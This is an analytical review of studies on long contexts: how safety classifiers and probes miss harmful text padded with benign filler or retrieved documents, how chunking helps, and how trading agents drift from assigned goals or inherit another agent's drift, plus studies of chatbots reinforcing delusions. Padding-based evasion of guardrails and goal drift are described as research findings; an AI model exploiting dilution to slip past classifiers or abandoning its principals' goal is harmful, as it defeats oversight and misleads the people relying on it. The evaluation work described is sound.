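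Judging by the totals, each passage probably appears at only one length, so the experiment doesn't pair passages across lengths. With about 1,100 unsafe passages at each length, sampling noise is only about three percentage points either way. But passages longer than 256 words can't fit in a 256-word input, so the passages at different lengths may also differ in kind.

### Recall falls by half, but not for every classifier

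Unsafe recall is the share of unsafe inputs that a classifier flags, and safe recall is the share of safe inputs that it lets through. These are the averages for 13 open classifiers:

| Unsafe recall | 256 words | 32,768 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in Wikipedia filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 points |
| Copies of the passage | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 points |

Chen and colleagues count 15 classifiers because they list the strict and loose settings of two Qwen models separately. Individual results with Wikipedia filler varied widely:

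| Classifier | Unsafe recall, 256 → 32,768 words | Safe recall, 256 → 32,768 words | Unusable responses at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% → 69% | 81% → 80% | 6.5% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% → 50% | 67% → 78% | 0% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66% → 15% | 92% → 98% | 0% |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 78% → 17% | 86% → 54% | 36.0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% → 0.1% | 84% → 57% | 39.7% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41% → 0% | 96% → 100% | 0% |

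An unusable response is one that the scoring software couldn't read as a verdict. The study counted it as wrong in either case, as a miss if the input was unsafe and as a false alarm if it was safe. Four classifiers gave such responses to at least 6.5% of the longest inputs, and only those four lost safe recall. In the other 11 rows of the study's results, safe recall rose by an average of 7.9 points. The overall average barely moved because these changes nearly cancel out. (The text gives it as −1.30 points, but the study's own table works out at +1.30.)

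Unusable responses don't explain the fall in unsafe recall, because the average fall is still 50 points without those four classifiers. The rise in safe recall shows that most of the classifiers labelled more inputs safe, whether or not they were. At the longest length, LlamaGuard3 flagged both unsafe and safe inputs about 4.5 times less often. A lower threshold for flagging inputs might recover some of the lost unsafe recall.

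Some inputs were also too long for the classifiers' context windows. ShieldGemma flagged nothing at 16,384 words or more. It was built on Gemma 2, which has a window of 8,192 tokens. The longest inputs exceed the 32,000-token window of the Mistral model behind WildGuard, but WildGuard's unsafe recall had already fallen to 14% at 4,096 words.

### Is dilution the main cause?

Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution causes most of the drop. The copies lost 17.9 points without any dilution, while inputs with Wikipedia filler lost 50.9. If length accounts for the 17.9 points, dilution accounts for the other 33, but this subtraction is weaker evidence than it seems.

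Repeating a passage changes more than the share of unsafe text. At 32,768 words, a 100-word passage appears about 330 times, and the classifier has to notice only one copy. Length could make it much worse at noticing any single copy without lowering its recall much, so the 17.9 points may understate the effect of length. But the figure may also overstate it, because heavy repetition can itself hurt performance, as it did for Claude in *VeriWorld*. And if one of the 13 classifiers fell from 65% to zero because the input didn't fit in its window, that alone would account for 5 of the 17.9 points.

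Subtracting one fall from the other also assumes that the effects of length and dilution add together, and the result depends on the scale. Length accounts for 35% of the total fall in percentage points, 46% in log-odds, and 21% when the proportion of recall that survives (79% with copies and 33% with Wikipedia filler) is compared on a log scale. The two causes may also interact. A classifier could handle a diluted passage in a short input and copies in a long one, but fail when the input is both long and diluted.

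Comparing the two fillers at a single length avoids this problem. At 32,768 words, the classifiers caught 67.5% of the inputs made of copies and 25.1% of those padded with Wikipedia text, so length alone can't explain the lower score. The 42-point gap still combines dilution, the extra unsafe evidence in the copies and any effect of the Wikipedia text itself.

Classifiers also caught unsafe prompts more often when the unsafe passage was at the beginning or end of the input than when it was in between. The gap was 7 points at 256 words and about 31 points at 16,384 words. Moving the passage doesn't change the share of the input that is unsafe, so a low share can't fully explain the missed prompts.

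A better control would keep the unsafe share of the input at, say, 10% as the input grows, and would use several different unsafe passages. The study plots recall against this share. For prompts, recall falls from 73.7% when the unsafe passage is more than half of the input to 31.7% when the passage is under 0.5%. But the lowest shares occur mainly in the longest inputs, so this plot doesn't separate the effect of share from the effect of length either.

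### Attention on the unsafe passage

In six of the classifiers, Chen and colleagues measured the share of attention that went from the last input token, where the model computes its verdict, to the unsafe passage. With Wikipedia filler, that share fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the input grew 128-fold, from 256 to 32,768 words. The passage therefore still received much more attention per word than the filler. The margin of the "unsafe" logit over the "safe" logit shrank in all six.

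Attention to the unsafe text increased when copies of it were added, but this was almost guaranteed, because the only other thing to attend to was the classifier's own instructions. The increase is therefore weak evidence for the team's conclusion that length itself doesn't draw attention away. The lead of the "unsafe" verdict is more informative, and it mostly held steady or grew as copies were added. If these six classifiers lost no recall, the other seven must have lost about 33 points each on average to produce the overall fall of 17.9. The apparent effect of length may therefore come from only some of the models, including some whose context windows were too short for the input.

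The team then hid parts of the input from the six models at the three longest lengths.

| Visible text | Inputs flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|
| Everything | 47.8% |
| Only the unsafe passage | 70.2% |
| An equal amount of filler, without the passage | 24.0% |

Cutting the visible text to the same size helped only when the unsafe passage remained, as expected. The gain from 47.8% to 70.2% is the better evidence for dilution, because the passage stayed the same and only the competing text was removed. But removing that text also removes any harmful effect of its content, so the gain is evidence for that explanation too. The 24% in the last row is a false-alarm rate, since those inputs contained no visible unsafe passage. Hiding text can itself disturb a model, as the experiments with masked filler showed.

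A further test changed attention directly, which Liu's study of accuracy had not done. Multiplying attention to the passage by eight in a selected 5% of heads raised unsafe recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same in randomly chosen heads changed almost nothing. Attention to the passage therefore affects the verdict, but this intervention recovered only a small part of the loss.

### Averaging over a million tokens

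Probes demonstrate dilution more cleanly. A probe is a small classifier that reads a larger model's internal activations instead of its text. It gives each token a score and combines the scores into one verdict. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of combining these scores on the same inputs in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They hid requests for help with cyberattacks in large amounts of code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens.

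Suppose a 200-token request scores +5 per token and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. A probe that takes the highest score still returns +5.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe, attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
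| Probe, highest average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe, highest single tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as classifier | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

All four probes were trained only on short prompts. Every row uses the same long inputs, so their length can't explain why one probe misses 99% of the attacks and another misses 3%. The signal is still present in the activations, but averaging dilutes it. Taking the maximum instead gives harmless tokens more chances to cause a false positive as the input grows, and one variant flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

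Neither Gemini 2.5 Flash nor Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more attacks in long prompts than in short ones. The long and short sets used different requests, so small differences mean little, and the test covers only one kind of misuse. Even so, severe dilution doesn't always make a language model fail as a classifier.

### One harmless document

The Wikipedia text may also do harm by making an input look innocent. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how classifiers handle retrieved documents by adding Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful queries. With five passages added, five classifiers changed their verdicts in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong.

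A single passage caused most of the flips, and using up to ten added few more. The number should have kept growing if the query's share of the text were decisive. On 1,569 harmless queries, most flips corrected false alarms. She and colleagues suggest that harmless informational text pushes classifiers towards "safe" regardless of the query, which fits the rise in safe recall in *LongGuard*. The screening in *LongGuard* may have strengthened this effect, because it kept only the pieces that every screening classifier labelled safe.

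The flip count does not show what share of the flips were errors, however. As the number of documents rose from one to ten, that share rose from 55% to 95% for Llama Guard 4 and from 50% to 75% for Llama Guard 3. These two classifiers therefore got worse with more text, as dilution predicts, although even ten documents make a much shorter input than the longest in *LongGuard*.

### Finding harmful sentences in a list

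In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (October 2025), Ghorbanpour and Fraser varied the share of harmful text and the length separately. They gave three general models with 7 or 8 billion parameters a numbered list of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. The sentences came from collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. Harmful sentences made up 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of each list. The lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and up to 30,000 for two of the models. Each setting had 128 random lists.

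At a given share of harmful sentences, recall tended to fall as the list grew, so dilution in the sense of a falling share can't be the cause. But the model also has more to report in a longer list. At about 30 tokens per sentence and a 25% share, it has to report about 5 harmful sentences in a 600-token list and about 250 in a 30,000-token list. *LongGuard* asked for only one verdict however long the input was.

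For inputs of the same length, recall rose with the share of harmful sentences, which supports the idea that diluting harmful sentences makes them harder to detect. Precision (the proportion of flagged sentences that are really harmful) rose too, but it would rise even if the model judged every sentence in isolation. For example, a model that detects 90% of harmful sentences and wrongly flags 10% of the others has a precision of 90% when half the sentences are harmful, but 32% when 5% are. A balanced score for both classes peaked when about 25% of the sentences were harmful.

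In a separate dilution test, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and lengthened the list from 20 to as many as 200 sentences. Recall and precision fell. They say this isolates dilution, but the list also became longer, as in *LongGuard*'s main experiment.

The two studies' recall curves move in the same direction, but they can't be compared point by point. Harmful sentences make up at least 5% of the input in the list study's main grid, while a 100-word passage makes up about 0.3% of *LongGuard*'s longest inputs. The results differ on position. The list study's models usually found harmful sentences best at the start of a list and worst at the end, whereas *LongGuard*'s classifiers did well with unsafe prompts at both ends.

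The list study also found that models flag text less readily when it appears in a list. When Llama 3 judged sentences one at a time, it called 71% of the hate-speech collection hateful, though the true figure was 38%. In lists, the models flagged roughly the right number of sentences but often the wrong ones. Some of the drop in recall therefore comes from flagging fewer sentences.

### Chunking

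If dilution causes the misses, the obvious remedy is chunking, which means splitting the input into short pieces, classifying each one, and flagging the whole input if any piece is unsafe. Chen and colleagues tried pieces of 64 to 512 words on six classifiers. For inputs of 32,768 words, using 256-word pieces raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 40.2 to 78.1. For inputs of 256 words, leaving the input whole worked best.

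Splitting inputs into pieces causes more false alarms. On safe inputs of 32,768 words, the false alarm rate rose from about 16% for whole inputs to 45% with 256-word pieces and 75% with 64-word pieces. The rate could be higher on ordinary documents, because the team had already removed Wikipedia text that set off the classifiers used for screening. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, it will flag 72% of harmless documents that have 128 pieces.

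A more careful version classifies the whole input first and, if the verdict is "safe", splits it into pieces sized to suit its length. Across five test sets, this raised the six classifiers' average score from 61.8 to 83.6. Two of those sets contain only attacks, so flagging too much can't lower the scores on them. On the main test, false alarms rose from 16.9% to 29.4%, and the longest inputs took 2.9 times as much processing. Two Nemotron classifiers improved by about 40 points, while PolyGuard didn't improve at all.

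A gain from chunking doesn't show whether length, dilution or the surrounding text caused the misses, and the same is true of Du and colleagues' copying remedy. Chunking can also miss a harmful request if it splits the request into pieces that each look harmless.

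## Long conversations and agent runs: length or history

In a long conversation or agent run, much of the added text is the model's own earlier output, including its replies, tool calls and mistakes. A context-fill control shows how much of a late change in behaviour comes from that output and how much from length.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of runs when the tempting request comes at the start, in 5% after 50,000 tokens of filler, and in 20% after 50,000 tokens of real work. The filler accounts for 3 of the 18 extra percentage points, and the other 15 come from something in the history.

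### A trading agent with a temporary goal

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example of this method. It studies goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. The agent manages a fictional investment fund. In each step, which represents one quarter, it receives news and growth forecasts and can look up emissions and buy or sell stocks. The fast-growing stocks have high emissions and the slow-growing ones absorb carbon, so the agent can't pursue profit and low emissions together.

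In the main experiment, the agent's goal is to minimise emissions, but it must first maximise profit until the fund reaches $5 billion. It has to notice by itself when the fund passes that mark, then sell the polluting stocks and buy clean ones. The profit phase lasts between 2 and 64 quarters, or about 2,900 to 90,800 tokens on average. The next ten quarters count towards the score. In one version, news articles and client emails press the agent to keep chasing profit during those ten quarters.

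Arike and colleagues scored drift in two ways, comparing each run with a baseline run that had no profit phase and no pressure. Drift through action is the drop in the share of the available budget that the agent invests in clean stocks. If the baseline agent invests 80% of its budget in them and the tested agent 60%, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction is the extra share of the final portfolio still in polluting stocks. Both scores range from 0 to 1, and each reported score is an average over 20 random seeds.

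A run that does better than its baseline scores zero, so random variation alone pushes the average score above zero. If there were no drift and the differences from baseline had a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score would be 0.04. All 20 runs of an agent also continue from a single recorded profit phase, so they show how the agent responds to that history but not how much the result would change with another.

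All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters (about 15,000 tokens), even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift through action in 240 runs, and drifted only slightly through inaction, in the hardest conditions.

### Distance or imitation

A longer profit phase puts more tokens between the instructions and the decisions, adds examples of the agent buying polluting stocks, and leaves the agent with a larger portfolio to manage. Arike and colleagues tested these three factors separately, with phases of up to 32 quarters, or about 39,000 tokens on average.

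To test the effect of distance, they replaced the whole profit phase with one user message that repeated a single token until it was as long as the original. This kept the instructions as far from the decisions as before, and the pressure to chase profit continued. Drift was much lower than with the real history and rose only slightly with length. The exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku's score for inaction.

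To test whether imitation caused the drift, the researchers kept the user messages but replaced every reply, tool call and tool response in the profit phase with a sentence of random strings. An agent that merely imitated these replies would call no tools and get the maximum drift score. Drift rose with the number of meaningless replies, and the models that had drifted most in the main experiment tended to be the most affected.

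The study also measured how well each test reproduced the main experiment by correlating their drift scores across the five lengths. The correlation is undefined for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The repeated-token results list GPT-4o twice, and the first entry is probably GPT-4o mini, judging by the order of the rows.

| Model | Action, repeated token | Action, meaningless replies | Inaction, repeated token | Inaction, meaningless replies |
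|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.48 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | −0.43 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

All six correlations are higher for the meaningless replies. But with five data points, a correlation has to exceed 0.878 to be statistically significant, and only GPT-4o's 0.890 does. Also, two curves that both rise with length will correlate whatever their causes.

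Arike and colleagues had other reasons to favour imitation as the explanation. When the instructions stated the goal forcefully, agents that faced pressure but had no profit phase hardly drifted. They could stay on course by repeating their earlier actions, whereas an agent leaving the profit phase had to change what it was doing. The team also cleared the context at the end of the profit phase but kept the portfolio. Drift then did not rise significantly with the length of the phase, so a complicated portfolio doesn't explain the trend.

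The evidence against distance as the cause of drift is stronger than the evidence for imitation. A single token repeated tens of thousands of times is a strange input, which would more likely add to the harm than hide it. The small effect therefore counts against distance, though it doesn't rule out a larger effect beyond 39,000 tokens. The meaningless replies are harder to interpret, because an agent that produces gibberish gets the maximum score without having adopted the profit goal, much as a confused reply can count as a refusal. The test shows that these models copy their own earlier replies, but not that copying caused the original drift. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

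They also swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profit phase than from its own. Sonnet made some wrong investments when it continued from GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences weren't statistically significant, but later work on newer models found a clearer effect.

### Drift inherited from another agent

The four models in the 2025 study date from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, March 2026) reports results for newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the same simulation. The agent's goal was now to maximise profit, and the messages pressed it to cut emissions. None of the newer models drifted beyond minor fluctuations over 30 quarters.

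Each model then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 quarters, and continued it for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Models that reason before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal.

A model's own history and GPT-4o mini's both cover 30 quarters of the same task under the same kind of pressure, so length can't easily explain why the model stays on course through its own history but drifts after GPT-4o mini's. A history in which the model behaved well is in some ways a better control than filler, because it has normal turns and sensible replies.

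However, the new model also inherits GPT-4o mini's portfolio. Menon and colleagues scored the portfolio as it stood in each quarter:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

The score is 0 when all the money is in the right stocks and 1 when it is all in the wrong ones. A model that takes over a drifted portfolio starts with a high score and has to sell stocks to lower it. In an experiment with a 32-quarter temporary goal, most models put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, but some of it may come from uncertainty about what to do with existing holdings. When the instructions explicitly required the agent to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held, GPT-5 mini followed the goal consistently, but most other models improved little or not at all. Giving each model the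 drifted portfolio with filler in place of the transcript would show how much the transcript contributes.

Models also drifted more after a 32-quarter temporary goal than after a 16-quarter one. The longer history contained more tokens and more bad examples, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

Another experiment used the model's own history. The model maximised profit for 15 quarters, and then the team rewrote the system prompt to make minimising emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Sonnet usually switched when it could reason first. The models that failed to switch could plausibly have been imitating their earlier actions, but the new goal was also at the start of a long context, so its distance from the latest turn may have played a part.

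Each trading experiment had ten seeds, but all the takeovers in the pressure test started from one GPT-4o mini run. The team also tested the agent on ranking patients in a simulated emergency room and found that the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the environment.

### Earlier verdicts and trivia questions

Language models that grade code or moderate comments often process many items in one conversation to save money. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested whether the earlier verdicts affect the later ones. Twelve models judged 63 items, deciding whether code was ready for production, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each item came either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts, which were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

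The length of the history made almost no difference on average. The correlation between the number of turns and the shift in verdicts was −0.001, and 5 turns had about the same effect as 50. These results don't show what happens between zero and five turns.

The direction of the shift is less certain than its size. The score measures the change in how often a model gives the history's majority answer, or "no" if the history is evenly split. The average scores were −11 points after mostly "no" verdicts, −10 after an even split, and +5 after mostly "yes". Temkit interprets the negative scores as a shift towards "no", but by the study's own formula they mean fewer "no" answers. A separate test on two models fits the formula, since mostly "no" and mostly "yes" histories both raised the probability that a response began with "Yes". If the formula is right, any history of verdicts makes these models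 more lenient, and they aren't simply imitating the majority. On either reading, an even split moved the verdicts almost as much as a mostly "no" history.

The evenly split history was meant to be neutral, but it still consisted of verdicts. Temkit therefore added a control with 50 factual questions, such as one asking for the capital of France, and their answers, and ran it on two models with 21 code-review items.

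| Model | Shift after 50 evenly split verdicts | Shift after 50 factual answers | p-value for the factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 30 points | 5 points | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45 points | 18 points | 0.005 |

All four shifts were in the same direction. Verdicts had a larger effect than trivia, and the difference was statistically significant in both models. Trivia alone also had an effect on Llama.

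GPT-4.1 Nano's 5-point shift after trivia was not significant, but a test with 21 items can't rule out an effect of filler. Temkit reports the shift as 0.29 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 5/0.29, or 17 points, and the standard error is about 17/√21, or 3.8 points. The 95% interval runs from a 13-point shift in the same direction as the verdicts' effect to a 3-point shift in the opposite direction.

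A test with 21 items has 80% power only for effects of about 0.64 standard deviations or larger, which is 11 points here. If trivia shifted Nano's verdicts by 5 points, the average effect across the whole study, the test had about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. Detecting a 5-point shift with 80% power would take about 95 items, and showing that any shift is smaller than 5 points would take about 100.

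The trivia matched the verdicts in number of turns but probably not in tokens, because a question about a capital city takes a few words and a code-review turn includes the code. Length could therefore explain some of the difference, although the flat curve between 5 and 50 turns makes a large contribution unlikely.

Temkit also concluded that the position of earlier verdicts doesn't matter. The shift was about the same whether five skewed turns were at the start of a 50-turn history (36 points), at the end (39) or spread throughout (38). But the other 45 turns were evenly split verdicts, and a history of 50 such verdicts shifted the same two models by 30 and 45 points, so the five skewed turns may have added nothing in any position.

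### Replies replaced by "Acknowledged"

Li, Li and colleagues (September 2026) applied a control for history to completed conversations in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took 627 tasks, such as writing code, querying a database or solving a mathematics problem, and revealed each instruction piece by piece over several turns. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, scored 14 to 22 points lower this way than when they received the whole instruction at once.

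The team then replayed the same user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". The model wrote only the final answer. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 2.7 points (95% interval 1.3 to 4.1).

This small average combines large effects in both directions. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that required calls to software functions, perhaps because the replacement removed premature guesses. They fell by 13 points on coding, where earlier drafts may have been useful. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15 points overall, while the other four models gained. Among the tasks with right-or-wrong scores, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these changes would probably have occurred if the tasks had been rerun with nothing changed.

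Replacing a long reply with one word also shortens the prompt, so the gain could have come from the shorter context. To test this, Li and colleagues made another version that repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The changes below are for the 264 conversations that had results for every version.

| Comparison | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
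| One-word replies against the originals | +6.9 points | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Length-matched replies against the originals | +6.8 points | 2.7 to 11.0 |
| Length-matched against one-word replies | −0.1 points | −3.9 to 3.5 |

The matched version shows that the gain doesn't depend on shortening the history. The last row also works like an equivalence test, because it rules out an average effect of the extra words larger than about 4 points in either direction. However, the team didn't set a margin in advance.

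That limit applies only to short histories. The 264 conversations averaged just under five replaced replies each, and no reply could exceed 1,000 tokens, so the matched version restored an average of at most about 5,000 tokens of history per conversation. Replies with the same word count can also differ in token count, especially if they contain code.

Li and colleagues next replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than with the full instruction. At least one replacement improved the score in 64% of them. The effect was almost unrelated to the distance between the edited reply and the final request (a correlation of −0.005), which gives little support to the idea that distance matters. But the 64% is probably inflated. The team chose conversations that had gone badly and tried about six edits in each, so some scores would have improved by luck. When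 the team reran 60 of the strongest edits twice more, 17 didn't have the same kind of effect in all three runs.

### Separating depth from content by regression

When researchers can't replace the history, they can try to separate its length from its content statistically. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with real chats from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. In the basic test, a model replies to an excerpt of up to 20 messages, and another model judges the reply. To test the effect of context, the researchers put earlier messages from the same conversation before the excerpt. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

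Those 350 messages add length, but they also add hundreds of exchanges in which a chatbot may have encouraged the user's beliefs. The team therefore fitted a regression with two explanatory variables, which has this general form:

rate of the behaviour = a + b × number of added messages + c × how often earlier replies already showed it

Here b is the effect of depth when earlier behaviour is held constant. For every 100 added messages, the share of replies that supported delusions rose by about 4 points, and the share that claimed a personal relationship with the user rose by about 6. The share that discouraged harm fell by about 4 points. Flattery and help with harmful acts showed no clear change. Moore and colleagues conclude that depth has an effect beyond that of the content of earlier replies.

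This method is weaker when depth and earlier behaviour rise together. If they correlate at 0.9, the standard error of b is 2.3 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. Collecting more conversations can reduce that uncertainty, but it can't remove the bias caused by errors in measuring earlier behaviour. In this study, the judge that scored the replies agreed with human labels 78% of the time.

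A worked example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose depth has no effect at all, and earlier behaviour has an effect of 1 for each standard deviation. Depth and true earlier behaviour correlate at r = 0.8, and a share q = 0.6 of the variation in the measured behaviour is real. The regression will then give depth an effect of

r(1 − q) / (1 − qr²) = 0.8 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.64) = 0.52

Without the second variable, the estimated effect of depth would have been 0.8. Adjusting for earlier behaviour removes only about a third of the false effect, and the rest still looks like an effect of length.

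The regression also does not control for anything else that changes as a conversation goes on, such as what the user has disclosed and how firmly they hold the belief. Placing an unrelated 350-message chat before the same excerpt would provide the missing control.

### What a replaced history still changes

Most of these experiments hold the final task fixed and replace what comes before it, but the replacement usually changes more than the content. Replacing the history with one long message of repeated tokens also removes dozens of turns. Using "Acknowledged" as a filler reply keeps the turns, but gives the model several examples of a one-word reply to imitate. If models copy their earlier replies, as the trading agents appeared to, even a meaningless reply can affect their later behaviour. Such replies may have caused some of the losses on coding tasks.

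The role attached to a piece of text can also change how a model responds. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models eight pieces of harmful advice in one field, such as finance, and then asked unrelated questions. (Peiyang Liu wrote neither of the earlier studies by a Liu.) Gemini 3.1 Pro gave harmful answers 30 to 32 percentage points more often when the advice appeared as example answers to continue than when it appeared as documents, where the rate was below 1%. When the advice appeared as a log of earlier assistant replies, the rate was 3.9%, but it rose to 52.3% when the prompt told the model to continue in the same style. Several other models showed no such gap. For a susceptible model, moving the same words from a user message into the assistant's turns could therefore change the result of a filler experiment.

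An agent's environment can also conflict with a replaced history. A trading agent may own stocks that its transcript never shows it buying, and a coding agent may find files that it has no record of writing. Either mismatch could confuse the model or make it more cautious.

Comparing a series of histories with the same number of tokens would separate more of these causes. Each row below differs from the previous one in one main feature.

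| History before the test request | What a difference from the row above would suggest |
|---|---|
| None | The starting point |
| One user message of ordinary, unrelated prose | An effect of length, or of having any other text |
| Many turns of unrelated work with sensible replies | An effect of turns and roles |
| Many turns of correct work on the same task | An effect of task content |
| The same work with an earlier lapse by the agent | An effect of the lapse |

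The files, portfolio and tools should be the same in every row. Each row should also include runs from many different histories, not just many runs from one.
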